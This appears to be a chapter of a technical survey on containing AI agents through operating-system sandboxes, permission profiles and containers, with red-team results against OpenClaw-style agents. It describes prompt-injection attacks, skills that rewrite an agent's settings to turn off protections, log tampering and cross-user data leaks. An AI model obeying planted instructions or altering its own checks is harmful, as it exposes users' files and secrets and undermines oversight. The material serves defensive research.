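The trusted computing base still contains language models, even though the agent is outside it. One model screens incoming text for manipulation, and another judges ambiguous calls. Zou and colleagues list both as weaknesses, describe the trusted computing base as large, and ask whether fixed rules and the eBPF limits could replace the model that judges calls. They support their security properties with informal arguments and leave machine-checked proofs for later. They have also yet to test speed and resistance to attack, including how accurate the labels remain when an attacker deliberately obscures the sources.

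## Codex, Windows and macOS: the agent as a restricted process or user

AIOS, SEAgent and AgentKernel each put a new layer of software between an agent and its tools. Agents that people run on their own computers mostly rely instead on controls the operating system already has. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs each command as a process with reduced rights. Windows can give an agent its own user account. On a Mac, an agent runs as an ordinary app, and the user decides which files and other apps it may use.

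### The default permissions in Codex

The Codex harness runs on the developer's computer, and the model runs in OpenAI's cloud. When the model generates a command, such as one that runs the project's tests, the harness executes it on the developer's computer. Without a sandbox, that command could do anything the developer can do there. *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, explains how the company restricts these commands and why it chose those restrictions.

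Users set the limits with a permission profile, which lists the files that commands may read or write and the network addresses they may contact. A profile for sorting photos could let commands change the pictures folder but block network access. OpenAI's *Permissions* documentation describes three built-in profiles. `:read-only` allows no changes, `:workspace` allows changes in the project folder and temporary directories, and `:danger-full-access` removes the sandbox's restrictions.

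OpenAI wanted conservative defaults that still let Codex do useful work. It gives these reasons for the `:workspace` profile:

| Default | Reason | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Commands may write in the project folder | Codex can edit code without asking about every change | Altered files can do harm when another program runs them |
| The `.git` and `.codex` directories stay read-only | Commands cannot directly change Codex's settings or the scripts that Git runs automatically | Git commands that write to `.git` need more access |
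| Commands may read most files the user can read | Compilers and build tools need files outside the project | Keys and passwords elsewhere on the machine may be readable |
| Commands have no network access | They cannot upload what they have read | Codex needs more access to download software |

The read-only directories help meet Anderson's requirement that a check be tamper-proof. The settings in `.codex` can include permission profiles, so a command that could edit them might loosen the rules for a later session.

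The broad read access is tolerable mainly because the network is off, so a command that finds an API key in a configuration file cannot send it anywhere. If a user turns the network on, commands have full network access unless the profile lists permitted domains. OpenAI's documentation warns that permitting a domain does not establish that it is trustworthy.

OpenAI also describes how a sandboxed command could cause harm after it has finished. Many projects keep local copies of the packages they use in a folder that Git ignores. If a command altered the local copy of Prettier, a code formatter, Git might not list the change. Editors often run Prettier when the user saves a file, so the altered copy would then run outside the sandbox with the user's full rights.

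The restrictions on a process end when it exits, but the files it wrote remain. A low-water-mark policy would have labelled the altered package as untrusted, and another rule could then have kept the editor from running it. Codex profiles have no such labels. OpenAI relies on the model's training to keep the actions that the sandbox allows in line with what the user wants, so security again depends partly on the model.

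A user can write a stricter profile. For the report task, suppose that the cloud drive also appears as a folder on the computer. This profile would let commands read the reports but not the payroll file in the `hr` folder:

```toml
default_permissions = "send-report"

[permissions.send-report]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.send-report.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
"~/Drive/reports" = "read"
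```

The `:minimal` entry covers the system files that common tools need. More specific entries override broader ones, so the reports folder stays readable even though the profile denies the rest of the disk. When two entries name the same path, "deny" takes precedence.

### Enforcement on three operating systems

On macOS, Codex writes its rules into a profile for Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox. On Linux, it combines bubblewrap, which restricts a program's view of the file system, with seccomp, the system-call filter that IsolateGPT also uses. Any process that a command starts inherits the same limits. If the operating system cannot enforce a profile, Codex does not run the command, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

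Windows had no equivalent that suited a coding agent. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why his team at OpenAI rejected three existing mechanisms:

- AppContainer gives an app only the capabilities it declares in advance. Codex runs shells, build tools and whatever other programs the task turns out to need, so nobody can write the declaration.
- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine. Codex has to work on the user's actual files with the user's actual tools, and the Home edition of Windows does not include Windows Sandbox.
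- Mandatory Integrity Control keeps less trusted processes from writing to more trusted files, much as the Biba model requires. To let Codex edit a project, the team would have had to mark the project's files as low-integrity, which would also have opened them to every other low-integrity process on the machine.

The team's first prototype used a feature called a write-restricted token. Windows identifies users, groups and login sessions by security identifiers, or SIDs, and it also accepts invented ones that belong to no real user. The team created a SID called `sandbox-write`. If W(f) is the set of identities that may write to file f, u is the user and S is the list of SIDs in the token, then a command may write to f only if

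u ∈ W(f) and S ∩ W(f) ≠ ∅

The setup program adds `sandbox-write` to the project folder's access-control list and explicitly denies `sandbox-write` write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`. A command can therefore change the project but not the user's other documents, although the user may write to both. The list S also contains the group "Everyone", so a command can also write to any folder that anyone on the machine may write to.

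The prototype could not reliably block network access. It changed settings that common tools read, sending their traffic to a dead address, but a program could ignore those settings and open its own connection. Windows Firewall could have blocked such connections, but its rules can match only a user or a program file, not an invented SID in a restricted token. A rule against `python.exe` would have cut off the user's own Python scripts as well as the agent's.

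The current version therefore runs commands under one of two local accounts that Codex creates, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. The firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from the offline account. Creating the accounts and firewall rules requires administrator rights, so a separate setup program does this and the harness runs without those rights, an example of privilege separation. Users who cannot grant administrator rights can use a weaker mode.

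A new Windows account normally cannot read another user's profile folder, which holds most personal files. This restriction would have protected many of the secrets that Codex can read by default, but the setup program grants the new accounts read access to the user's folder because developers' tools often depend on files there.

### What the Codex sandbox does not cover

Permission profiles apply to commands that Codex runs on the computer. They do not apply to app connectors, MCP servers or the tools Codex uses to operate a browser or the screen, which have separate controls. The sandbox in Anthropic's Claude Code is similarly limited. It covers shell commands, but the agent's file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

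The kernel checks every file access by a sandboxed command, but the agent as a whole is not subject to complete mediation. A command's output goes back to the model. If that output contains a key from a configuration file, the model could include the key in a call to a connector, which the ban on network access for commands would not block.

In July 2026, OpenAI still labelled permission profiles as beta in its documentation and warned that they might change. The sandbox itself is already on by default.

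### Windows: agent accounts and execution containers

Maruccia's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11 will become an agentic OS* describes Agent Workspace, a feature in which an agent works in its own Windows session under its own user account while the person keeps using the computer. The agent gets limited access to folders such as Documents, Downloads and Pictures. Microsoft said that a workspace would use fewer resources than a full virtual machine, and offered the feature to registered testers as an experimental preview.

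In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), as part of a plan to build containment and identity for agents into Windows itself. A developer lists the files, network addresses and other resources an agent may use in a JSON file. MXC translates the list into the controls of whichever container the developer chooses, and the agent cannot change its own rights. There are four kinds, as Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* and IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* describe:

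| Container | Separation from the user | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Restricted process, with AppContainer mechanisms on Windows, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux | Quick jobs, such as running code the model has written |
| Session (Windows only) | Separate account, desktop and clipboard | Long tasks and programs with windows and buttons |
| WSL | Linux environment on Windows | Development with Linux tools |
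| MicroVM (experimental) | Small virtual machine that relies on the processor's hardware | High-risk work |

A session container protects files and also keeps the agent's clipboard and screen separate from the user's. Programs in one Windows session share both, so an agent in the user's session might read a password the user has just copied. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) notes that a session container also has its own input devices and identity. An organization can therefore audit the agent's actions and set rules that apply only to it.

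An agent that stays in the user's own session is harder to tell apart from the user. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes tagging the processes that an agent starts, so that their actions can be logged as the agent's. It also suggests still having a person confirm sensitive actions.

MXC's process container relies on the kind of advance declaration that led Wiesen's team to reject AppContainer. Microsoft helps developers find out what to declare by letting them record attempts that the policy does not allow. "Enforcement" mode blocks these attempts. "Learning" mode blocks and records them, and "permissive" mode records them but lets them through unless another Windows protection stops them. These records are available only for process containers on Windows.

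The record of a permissive run shows what the agent tried to do, which may differ from what its task required. If the agent followed a planted instruction during the run, the record would list the resulting access beside the legitimate ones, and a developer who copied the whole list into the policy would permit that access from then on.

InfoQ (2026) reported in June that the preview's own documentation warned against treating it as a complete security boundary. Microsoft declared MXC generally available on Windows 11 on 7 October 2026, with support in products including GitHub Copilot and Codex. At that point the microVM container was still experimental, and Microsoft had not yet released the planned controls that would let a company's administrators add their own restrictions through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service.

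### macOS 27.3: narrower permissions for apps

macOS already asked for consent in several situations. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* explains that an app needs the user's permission to open files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network volumes. Full Disk Access removes most of these limits, and the user has to grant it in System Settings. Apple intended it for software such as backup programs, which have to read everything.

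On 2 October 2026 Apple told developers that some of them were using Full Disk Access in ways that could expose files, mail, messages and browsing history without users understanding the consequences. *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Help Net Security, 2026) notes that an app that can read messages also exposes the people who wrote them. Apple said it was acting partly because AI agents were becoming more autonomous. *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS* (Moren, 2026) quotes Apple's promise that users would be able to grant such access only "with very explicit user action".

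The changes arrived on 16 November in the second test version of macOS 27.3. They split a broad permission, Device Control and Data Access, into two. "Accessibility" is for assistive technology, and "System & App Protection Override" is for automation tools that control other apps. An app with the override can operate other programs and record what the user types, according to IlSoftware.it's *macOS limita il Full Disk Access*.

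Users can now narrow both the override and Full Disk Access. Mynavi News' *Apple、フルディスクアクセスなどMacの権限設定を細分化 AIエージェント普及で* (2026) explains that a user can choose which apps an automation tool may control and, for each one, whether the tool must ask every time. Some apps that request Full Disk Access can instead be given access to specific protected folders, so a tool that searches one folder doesn't need access to the user's mail. An indicator appears while one app controls another through the override.

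The new rules apply only to new requests, so an agent that already had Full Disk Access keeps it until the user removes it, as Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports. Makers of backup and assistive software can apply for an exemption that preserves the old behaviour on new installations.

Apple released a third test version about two weeks after the second. appgefahren's *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 ist da* gives December 2026 as the expected date of the final release. Until then, the narrower permissions are available only to people who install the test versions.

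Apple's permissions belong to an app and persist between tasks unless the user chooses to be asked each time. An agent that needed the mail program for one request can therefore use it again for a different one. Sharma and Grossman found the same problem in AC4A.

### A process, an account or a virtual machine

These products draw the boundary around the agent in three different places, and the choice affects how precisely the host can write rules for it:

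| Boundary | What the host can tell apart | What it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The agent's commands and the user's other programs, where the system supports rules for a single process | The agent and the user, in any control that checks only the account |
| Separate account | The agent's files, connections and log entries and the user's | Two tasks that the agent does under the same account |
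| Virtual machine | Shared files and network traffic that cross the machine's boundary | Individual programs and file accesses inside the machine |

OpenAI prefers a restricted process because it fits most closely into a developer's existing work. A developer's laptop often holds a mix of tools and settings that would take effort to reproduce elsewhere. But the firewall problem on Windows shows the limit of this approach, since a control that recognizes only accounts can't single out an agent that doesn't have its own. The current Codex sandbox on Windows uses the agent's account to control the network and a restricted token to control writing.

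A virtual machine gives the host the best protection against hostile software running inside it. Its files are separate from the host's by default, so that software can't read a secret stored elsewhere on the computer unless someone shares it. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) released prototypes that bring some of this separation to existing agents. Claude Code, Codex or Pi runs as usual, but each command it issues runs in a separate Linux environment that can access only the folders and network hosts the user has allowed. Commands therefore lose the broad read access that Codex's default profile gives them, and tools installed on the host are no longer automatically available.

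Even a strong boundary does not limit what an agent does with a password or key inside it. Help Net Security's *Nono* describes a sandbox, Nono, that gives a tool a stand-in for each secret. As with Cloudflare's Gatekeepers, a program outside the sandbox keeps the real secret and uses it only in requests to an approved service. The tool's authority ends when its call does, but during the call it can still send harmful requests to the approved service.

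Strands Box, a sandbox that Amazon Web Services released as a preview in October 2026, also takes earlier actions into account. It sends shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints that share one history. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) gives the example of a rule that blocks outgoing web requests after the agent has read a file of customer data, whichever program read it. This rule resembles Silverlock's ratchet. The rule misses files that the user has granted to the sandbox directly, because the history doesn't record reads of those files. Strands Box also needs more trusted code than a simple sandbox, and its designer, Marc Brooker, warns that a bug in that code could let an action bypass the policy.

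### The report task on a personal computer

Suppose the agent in the report task is Codex with its default profile, which lets it read both the Q3 report and the payroll file. It reads Dana's message through a mail connector and looks for the file with ordinary commands. The sandbox blocks the connection if Codex tries to send either file with a command, but it does not apply to the connector, so Codex can send either file that way.

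The stricter profile shown earlier would keep commands from opening the payroll file because that file is outside the reports folder. The profile doesn't check who asked for a file, so it would still let commands open another file in the reports folder if the outsider had named one. A profile that allowed only the Q3 report would prevent this but, like a narrow Progent policy, it could not be written until someone had read Dana's message.

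With a separate Windows account for the agent, the log entry for opening the payroll file could name that account. If the agent ran in the user's own account, the entry might look like the user's work. The separate account also gives the agent its own row in the access matrix, but the outsider still has no row.

*Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*, in International Business Times Australia, gives the example of a user who lets an agent control Mail but not Messages. This permission covers any email the agent sends through Mail, including a harmful one. According to the same article, the new controls do not eliminate prompt injection.

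In each case the operating system can identify which process or account is acting, which file it opens and which machine it contacts, but not whether a request to open the payroll file came from the user's sentence or the outsider's. A host sandbox can still prevent the leak by blocking access to the payroll file or the network, but it cannot refuse only the outsider's requests for the file.

### Approval prompts and fatigue

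Products ask the user about actions when the sandbox's rules can't settle whether to allow them. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers in Codex. The sandbox determines what a command can do, and an approval policy determines when Codex must ask the user first, for example before it uses the network or runs something outside the sandbox.

Before OpenAI built the Windows sandbox, Codex users on Windows had to either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read a file, or switch on full access and approve nothing. With a sandbox, commands that stay within its limits can run without approval. OpenAI presents this as a way to reduce "approval fatigue", the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many. Claude Code offers the same option as auto-allow mode. Without it, sandboxed commands still go through the usual permission checks.

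Each prompt should also be more informative if Codex asks only when a command needs the network or a file outside the project, because such requests are out of the ordinary. This inference from the design doesn't show how carefully people read the remaining prompts. An approval can also carry more risk than before, because the approved command may run without a sandbox.

The 93% approval rate that Tu and Tu attribute to Anthropic does not prove fatigue, since attentive users would also approve legitimate requests. A test of fatigue would have to include requests that users should refuse and measure whether users refuse fewer of these as prompts increase.

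Many agents run without any human review, which Amazon Web Services calls "YOLO mode". 24 Kanal's *Будьте обрежені* reports that in July 2026, Codex deleted the home directories of some users who had turned on full access and turned off automatic review. OpenAI explained that the model had tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the variable that points to the home directory, and had then deleted the real home directory by mistake. The default profile would have confined the deletion to the project folder and temporary directories.

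For its own staff, OpenAI turns on automatic review of approval requests and requires Codex to stay in the sandbox. A managed list allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. This leaves fewer decisions to the user. If the automatic reviewer is a language model, though, it can make the kind of mistake that Anthropic measured in its own classifiers.

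Some early testers complained on Reddit that they could not dismiss Apple's new indicator, even for window managers they had approved long ago. These are a few anecdotes, but they bear on Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability, because people look for ways to remove a protection that annoys them. According to *macOS 27.3*, an article on the German site ifun.de, Apple lets users turn off the new warnings with typed commands, but this also limits the new controls.

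A system can sometimes apply a fixed rule instead of asking the user. When an app tries to open data belonging to another developer's app, macOS 27 no longer shows a prompt and refuses by default, as *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* explains. This works because few apps have a good reason to read each other's private data. But an agent often has a good reason to send an email, so refusing every email would make it useless for the report task.

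## OpenClaw and three variants tested against operating-system defences

Codex and the Windows containers restrict an agent's commands before the agent starts. OpenClaw, an open-source agent by Peter Steinberger that appeared in November 2025, starts with far fewer restrictions. People talk to it through a messaging app, and it can work with local files, run shell commands, read mail and use its owner's accounts on web services. By default it runs commands on the host without asking for approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this default as intentional for an assistant with one trusted operator.

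Users extend OpenClaw by installing skills, and marketplaces offer more than a million of them. A skill is mainly a written description of how to reach a goal with the available tools, though it can also include its own programs. The model reads the description and chooses tool calls as it works, so the same skill can lead to different calls in different contexts. This makes it hard to list a skill's permissions in advance. OpenClaw can also install skills itself or change its own code.

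OpenClaw quickly became popular, and by May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. By late April, its public record listed more than 100 vulnerabilities, five of them critical, and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal had documented hundreds of malicious skills. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that 135,000 OpenClaw installations were exposed to the internet in early 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), the Dutch data protection authority told people and organisations not to run OpenClaw on systems that hold sensitive data.

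In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar agents to find out which operating-system defences they had and whether those defences worked.

### Four agents and an eight-part analogy

Pirch and colleagues sorted OpenClaw-style agents into four types and tested the most-starred project of each. OpenClaw represents agents built for broad functionality. The other three are:

- IronClaw, a reimplementation that puts security first. Its core is in Rust, a language that prevents common memory errors, and it runs tools in a sandbox based on WebAssembly, a format for running code in isolation.
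- Nanobot, which aims for code that people can read and audit. Its core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of Python.
- NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper, which runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a container. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) lists its controls: seccomp, another Linux feature called Landlock that restricts file access, a separate network environment, and a policy on outgoing connections.

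The comparison rests on an analogy with eight parts:

| Agent | Operating system | Shared role |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | User | Untrusted actor |
| Harness | Kernel | Mediator |
| Tools | System calls | Interface to functions |
| Skills | Programs | Executable unit |
| Model's context | Memory | Temporary storage |
| Files | Disk | Permanent storage |
| Gateway | Network | Communication |
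| Timed tasks and regular wake-ups | Scheduler | Planning of work |

The gateway receives incoming messages and controls who may talk to the agent. Pirch and colleagues single it out because this function is usually implicit in models of operating systems.

If the model is treated as an untrusted user, the harness must enforce its rules even when an attacker has complete control of the model. But in many of these agents, the harness, the tools and the code that manages files all run with the same privileges. A tool call can therefore change the software that should check it, which violates Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. The agents' standing instructions often include warnings about prompt injection, but these are only text in the model's input, and later text can override them.

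The analogy also doesn't distinguish between the people who may send messages to one agent, because the harness has a single "user", the model, which makes requests for all of them. This distinction matters in the tests.

Pirch and colleagues examined nine kinds of defence. They counted a defence as partial if it covered only some of the ways in or needed extra configuration. Their descriptions give this picture:

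| Defence | What the agents had |
|---|---|
| Fixed interface to files and devices | NemoClaw restricts file paths and keeps credentials away from the agent, but a skill can still replace a trusted tool |
| Process isolation | None of the four separates one tool's data from another's in the model's context |
| Sandboxing | NemoClaw confines the whole agent, and IronClaw confines tools that it calls directly. Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default, and OpenClaw does not use one by default |
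| Permissions for each application | IronClaw has four coarse permissions for tools in its sandbox |
| Network filtering | NemoClaw filters the agent's connections, and IronClaw has a list of web addresses that tools may contact |
| Safer programming language | IronClaw's core is in Rust |
| Small trusted computing base | Nanobot keeps most functions outside its core |
| Protected logs | Most agents keep simple log files that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite |
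| Separation of instructions from data | No agent has a reliable method, though IronClaw tries to detect prompt injection |

No agent had the full set of defences. Pirch and colleagues argue that combining the defences the four projects already had would make such agents safer without new research.

### How the tests worked

The researchers installed each agent in its own virtual machine and saved a snapshot once it was ready for use. Before every run they restored the snapshot, so nothing left over from one test could affect the next. They then ran one of 16 scenarios and watched what the agent did to the machine.

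An agent's reply is poor evidence of what it has done, and the agent may undo a change before anyone looks. The team therefore used eBPF, the Linux feature that AgentKernel uses for its own checks, to monitor events such as file writes from inside the host's kernel. This monitor also tracked any processes and containers the agents started. An attack counted as successful if the monitor detected the forbidden event before a time limit.

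Eleven scenarios assume a hostile person whom the gateway allows to message the agent. The other five assume a hostile skill. In both cases the attacker knows the agent's source code and default settings but has no direct access to the computer. Each scenario targets one kind of protection:

- Two concern the interface to the machine. They test whether the agent runs commands contained in untrusted material, and whether a skill can bring in new code and run it unchecked.
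- Five concern isolation between users, between skills, and between tools and the agent's memory.
- Five concern the sandbox, which should protect the agent's code, settings and standing instructions as well as passwords and other secrets on the host.
- Two concern communication, namely messages to people who are not part of the conversation and requests to arbitrary web addresses.
- Two concern the integrity of logs and security audits.

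Pirch and colleagues used the projects' recommended settings wherever possible. They switched on Nanobot's sandbox because its documentation recommends it, but left OpenClaw at its defaults. In the main test, all four agents used Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba. The researchers tried each scenario up to three times and considered the agent's protection to have failed if any attempt succeeded.

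### What the agents stopped

The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded. Four scenarios did not apply to IronClaw and one did not apply to Nanobot, because the agent lacked the relevant feature or another constraint made the test meaningless.

| Protection tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Interface to the machine | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
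| Process isolation | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network filtering | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| System logging | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference. With its sandbox on, Nanobot blocked all five attacks in that group, while OpenClaw, which ran without one, blocked none. IronClaw and NemoClaw each left one gap. An attacker could change IronClaw's settings and use them to turn off other protections. NemoClaw protected its settings and the host's secrets but let the attacker read the agent's standing instructions.

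NemoClaw's container did little to separate the users and skills inside it. OpenClaw failed all five isolation tests in the container, just as it did on its own. NemoClaw also runs the gateway and the tools under different user accounts. In a later study, *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), this separation changed the aggregate results by only a few percentage points, since it does not confine the individual file accesses and tool calls that a skill triggers.

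Two attacks succeeded against all four agents, none of which had a control for either. In one, a person obtained data that another user had given to the same agent. In the other, the agent sent a message to someone outside the conversation, although these agents are built mainly to reply to whoever contacts them.

IronClaw also failed the web-request test despite its list of permitted addresses. NemoClaw, which filters traffic for the whole sandbox, passed. Pirch and colleagues point out that restricting one route achieves little if the agent has another. Complete mediation therefore requires filtering everything that leaves the agent, whether through browsing, mail, messaging or shell commands.

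OpenClaw's audit feature failed in a simpler way. It looks for dangerous code in skills, but it recognised only one form of a certain instruction and missed equivalent forms. Pirch and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's result partly to its many features and partly to immature code that fell short of the project's own security plans.

### Missing engineering and the shared context

Many of these failures have little to do with language models. Any flaw in a program is dangerous if the program can delete its own logs or rewrite its own settings. Operating systems solved the logging problem with files that ordinary programs can add to but not change. An agent's harness could do the same, and could also refuse to run a tool whose code has changed since installation.

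The leak between users also has a conventional remedy. The harness could keep a separate conversation store and working folder for each person, and give the model access only to those of the current user. A request for someone else's data would then fail even if the model did not refuse it.

Messages to outsiders are harder to restrict. A rule that lets the agent reply only to the person who wrote to it would have stopped this attack on all four agents. It would also block the report task if the user requested it over Telegram, because the report has to go to Dana. A list of approved recipients that includes Dana would let the email through, but the agent could still attach the payroll file.

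Pirch and colleagues say that some capabilities of these agents remain insecure by design. In all the designs so far, the model's context mixes instructions with data, and they describe this problem as having no known fix. They compare defences against prompt injection to the no-execute protection in conventional computers, but the agent defences are not a dependable boundary because they rely on recognising hostile text.

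They suggest narrowing the context so that each tool call gets only the data it needs, labelled with its origin, and can pass results on only through defined channels. This would keep a faulty weather skill from reading a mail skill's output but, like IsolateGPT's separate processes, it would help less when a task needs both skills.

### What the scores measure

A count of 16 out of 16 does not mean that every attempt on OpenClaw works. If a scenario succeeds with probability p on each trial, the chance of at least one success in three trials is

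1 − (1 − p)³

At p = 0.2 this is about 49%, so a weakness that shows up in one run out of five would enter the table about half the time. For the same reason, a blocked attack is weak evidence of safety, and Anderson's objection to testing by attack also applies. The scores are best read as a list of protections that were absent or incomplete.

The results are less useful for ranking the agents. IronClaw and Nanobot both let seven attacks through, but three more scenarios applied to Nanobot. Leaving out a feature prevents attacks on it, which is a real benefit of a small design, but it also means the agent does less. Nanobot's perfect sandboxing score depends on a setting that users have to turn on, whereas OpenClaw's result comes from its defaults. The scenarios also differ in severity, so an agent with a few serious holes could be worse off than one with many minor ones.

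Pirch and colleagues repeated the tests on two of the agents with other models, to check that they were measuring the software around the model:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, OpenClaw (of 16) | Attacks that succeeded, IronClaw (of 12) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

The paper concludes that the choice of model has negligible impact on a substantial part of the attacks. That fairly describes IronClaw, but changing the model had a large effect on OpenClaw. With GPT-5.5, none of the five sandboxing attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, even though it had no sandbox, because the model did not comply with them.

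This does not make OpenClaw's design safer, because a model's refusal isn't a security boundary. Gemini 2.5 Pro at first refused to reveal another user's secret in IronClaw, but revealed it after a simple prompt injection. GPT-5.5 also retrieved the secret, but showed only a redacted version. To save money, the researchers did not adapt the failed attacks on OpenClaw to the newer models, so the lower numbers may understate what a persistent attacker could do. A compliant model such as Qwen is therefore better for finding missing protections, while measuring how often real users would be harmed would require current models and many more trials.

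Pirch and colleagues' sixteen scenarios also cannot cover the whole system, and they leave out longer chains of attacks. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tests six agents with 205 cases in 13 categories. These categories follow the stages of a break-in, such as gaining privileges and moving through a network, so they show how an attack can spread. Pirch and colleagues' grouping makes it easier to see which defence was missing.

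### Did OpenClaw promise to separate its users?

The tests assume that people who do not trust each other share one gateway, a setup that OpenClaw's documentation says is unsupported. OpenClaw supports one "trust boundary" per gateway, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message the agent shares its authority. The documentation recommends separate gateways for people who do not trust each other, preferably on separate machines or user accounts. OpenClaw published this limit before the paper appeared. The project takes no action on reports that assume hostile users on one gateway, or on reports of prompt injection that bypasses no other control, and closes them.

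Under these terms, OpenClaw did not promise to prevent the leak between users. Pirch and colleagues respond that security should not depend on expert knowledge, and that they tested what a typical user would install. OpenClaw's position is reasonable for an agent on one person's laptop, but people also share these agents. UNU warns that the default session mode puts everyone's conversations in one context, so in a shared installation one user's history, files and keys become visible to another.

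Even if the users trust one another, an outsider who is not allowed to message the agent can still reach it through a message it reads on a trusted user's behalf.

### Changes since May 2026

Pirch and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of all four agents. OpenClaw has changed a great deal since the version they tested, 2026.4.15. An advisory listed by CraftedSignal, a security news feed, describes a flaw in versions before 2026.4.23 that let a compromised model write unsafe settings through OpenClaw's configuration tool. The fix addresses the kind of failure that the settings test exposed, though not necessarily every route to it. TechSpot reports that version 2026.8.1, which the project calls OpenClaw 2.0, included more than 16,000 merged code changes, roughly half of all the changes merged in the project's history.

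The same version fixes flaws that the security firm Trail of Bits had found in an audit. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, and says that the developers fixed all the issues that called for action. Several arose because OpenClaw checked one resource and then acted on another, or lost track of permissions when a request took several steps. Some running tasks also kept access after it was revoked. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this problem in 1975, when they advised caution in reusing the result of an earlier check.

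OpenClaw describes its newer architecture as having a gateway that holds the credentials and can send commands to a separate sandbox. The agent can use a placeholder for a password while an optional proxy inserts the real one at the network boundary. OpenClaw concludes that "a fully compromised agent context holds nothing worth exfiltrating". This could be true of passwords stored that way, but the context still contains any mail and files the agent has read.

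The newer version also labels stored memories by origin. Once a tool has returned something from the network, everything the model writes for the rest of that turn counts as untrusted, and the background process that builds long-term memories excludes untrusted material. This works like a low-water-mark policy for memory. It should make it harder for a planted sentence to influence later sessions, but it doesn't control what the agent does with that sentence in the current session.

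OpenClaw still has two of the defaults that matter most for Pirch and colleagues' results. Sandboxing is off unless the operator turns it on, and OpenClaw acknowledges that only the sandbox can stop an agent that runs commands on the host from reading the host's files. By default, an agent outside the sandbox can also read the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway, including other users' transcripts. For organisations that serve several groups, OpenClaw recommends a separate gateway for each group. Its tool for giving each group its own container, credentials and network is still experimental.

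## Three coding agents checked against 116 operating-system mechanisms

Pirch and colleagues checked for nine kinds of defence and left coding agents out of their study. In October 2026, Li and colleagues examined the coding agents that developers run on their own computers, using a much longer list from two standard operating-systems textbooks. The textbook list includes protections that no agent has ever had, which a list built from known attacks or from the parts that agents have would omit.

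AIOS and AgentKernel put an operating system underneath the agent. Li and colleagues argue that a deployed agent already is one, because it meets three criteria:

- It shares the host's files, processes, memory and network connections among several activities, such as the main task, background jobs and sub-agents (agents that the main one starts for part of the work).
- These activities reach outside resources only through a fixed interface that the agent controls, the tool call.
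- It keeps memory, settings and schedules that outlast a session and influence later ones.

A chatbot meets none of these. Li and colleagues found all three in Claude Code, Codex CLI (the command-line version of Codex), Google's Gemini CLI, and two open platforms, OpenHands and AutoGPT.

The interface criterion fits poorly once an agent has a shell, because programs started from the shell open files through the host's kernel without further tool calls. The checklist is still useful, because an agent that manages so many resources needs protections whether or not we call it an operating system.

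### The list and its verdicts

The list has 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems, including processes, files, networking, identity, time and packaging. For each mechanism, Li and colleagues looked for a counterpart in product documentation, source code and research on agents, and then gave a verdict:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Isomorphic | It works essentially as in an operating system | Reading a file | 11 |
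| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's compliance or on a check that another route avoids | A file tool refuses a path that the shell accepts | 26 |
| Missing | The researchers found no counterpart | A memory limit for each task | 65 |
| Mutated | It exists but behaves so differently that the usual reasoning fails | Resuming a session restores its text but not its live state | 14 |

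These four verdicts add up to 116. Li and colleagues also mark nine mechanisms as "novel", meaning that they have no operating-system analogue, but these are already counted under the other verdicts (six are missing, two mutated and one degraded). It is hard to see how a mechanism on a list of operating-system mechanisms, such as the privilege ring, which is one of the nine, could have no operating-system analogue. The mark makes more sense as a sign that the agent's version of a mechanism has some unusual consequence. Tokens, for example, are both computing work and money.

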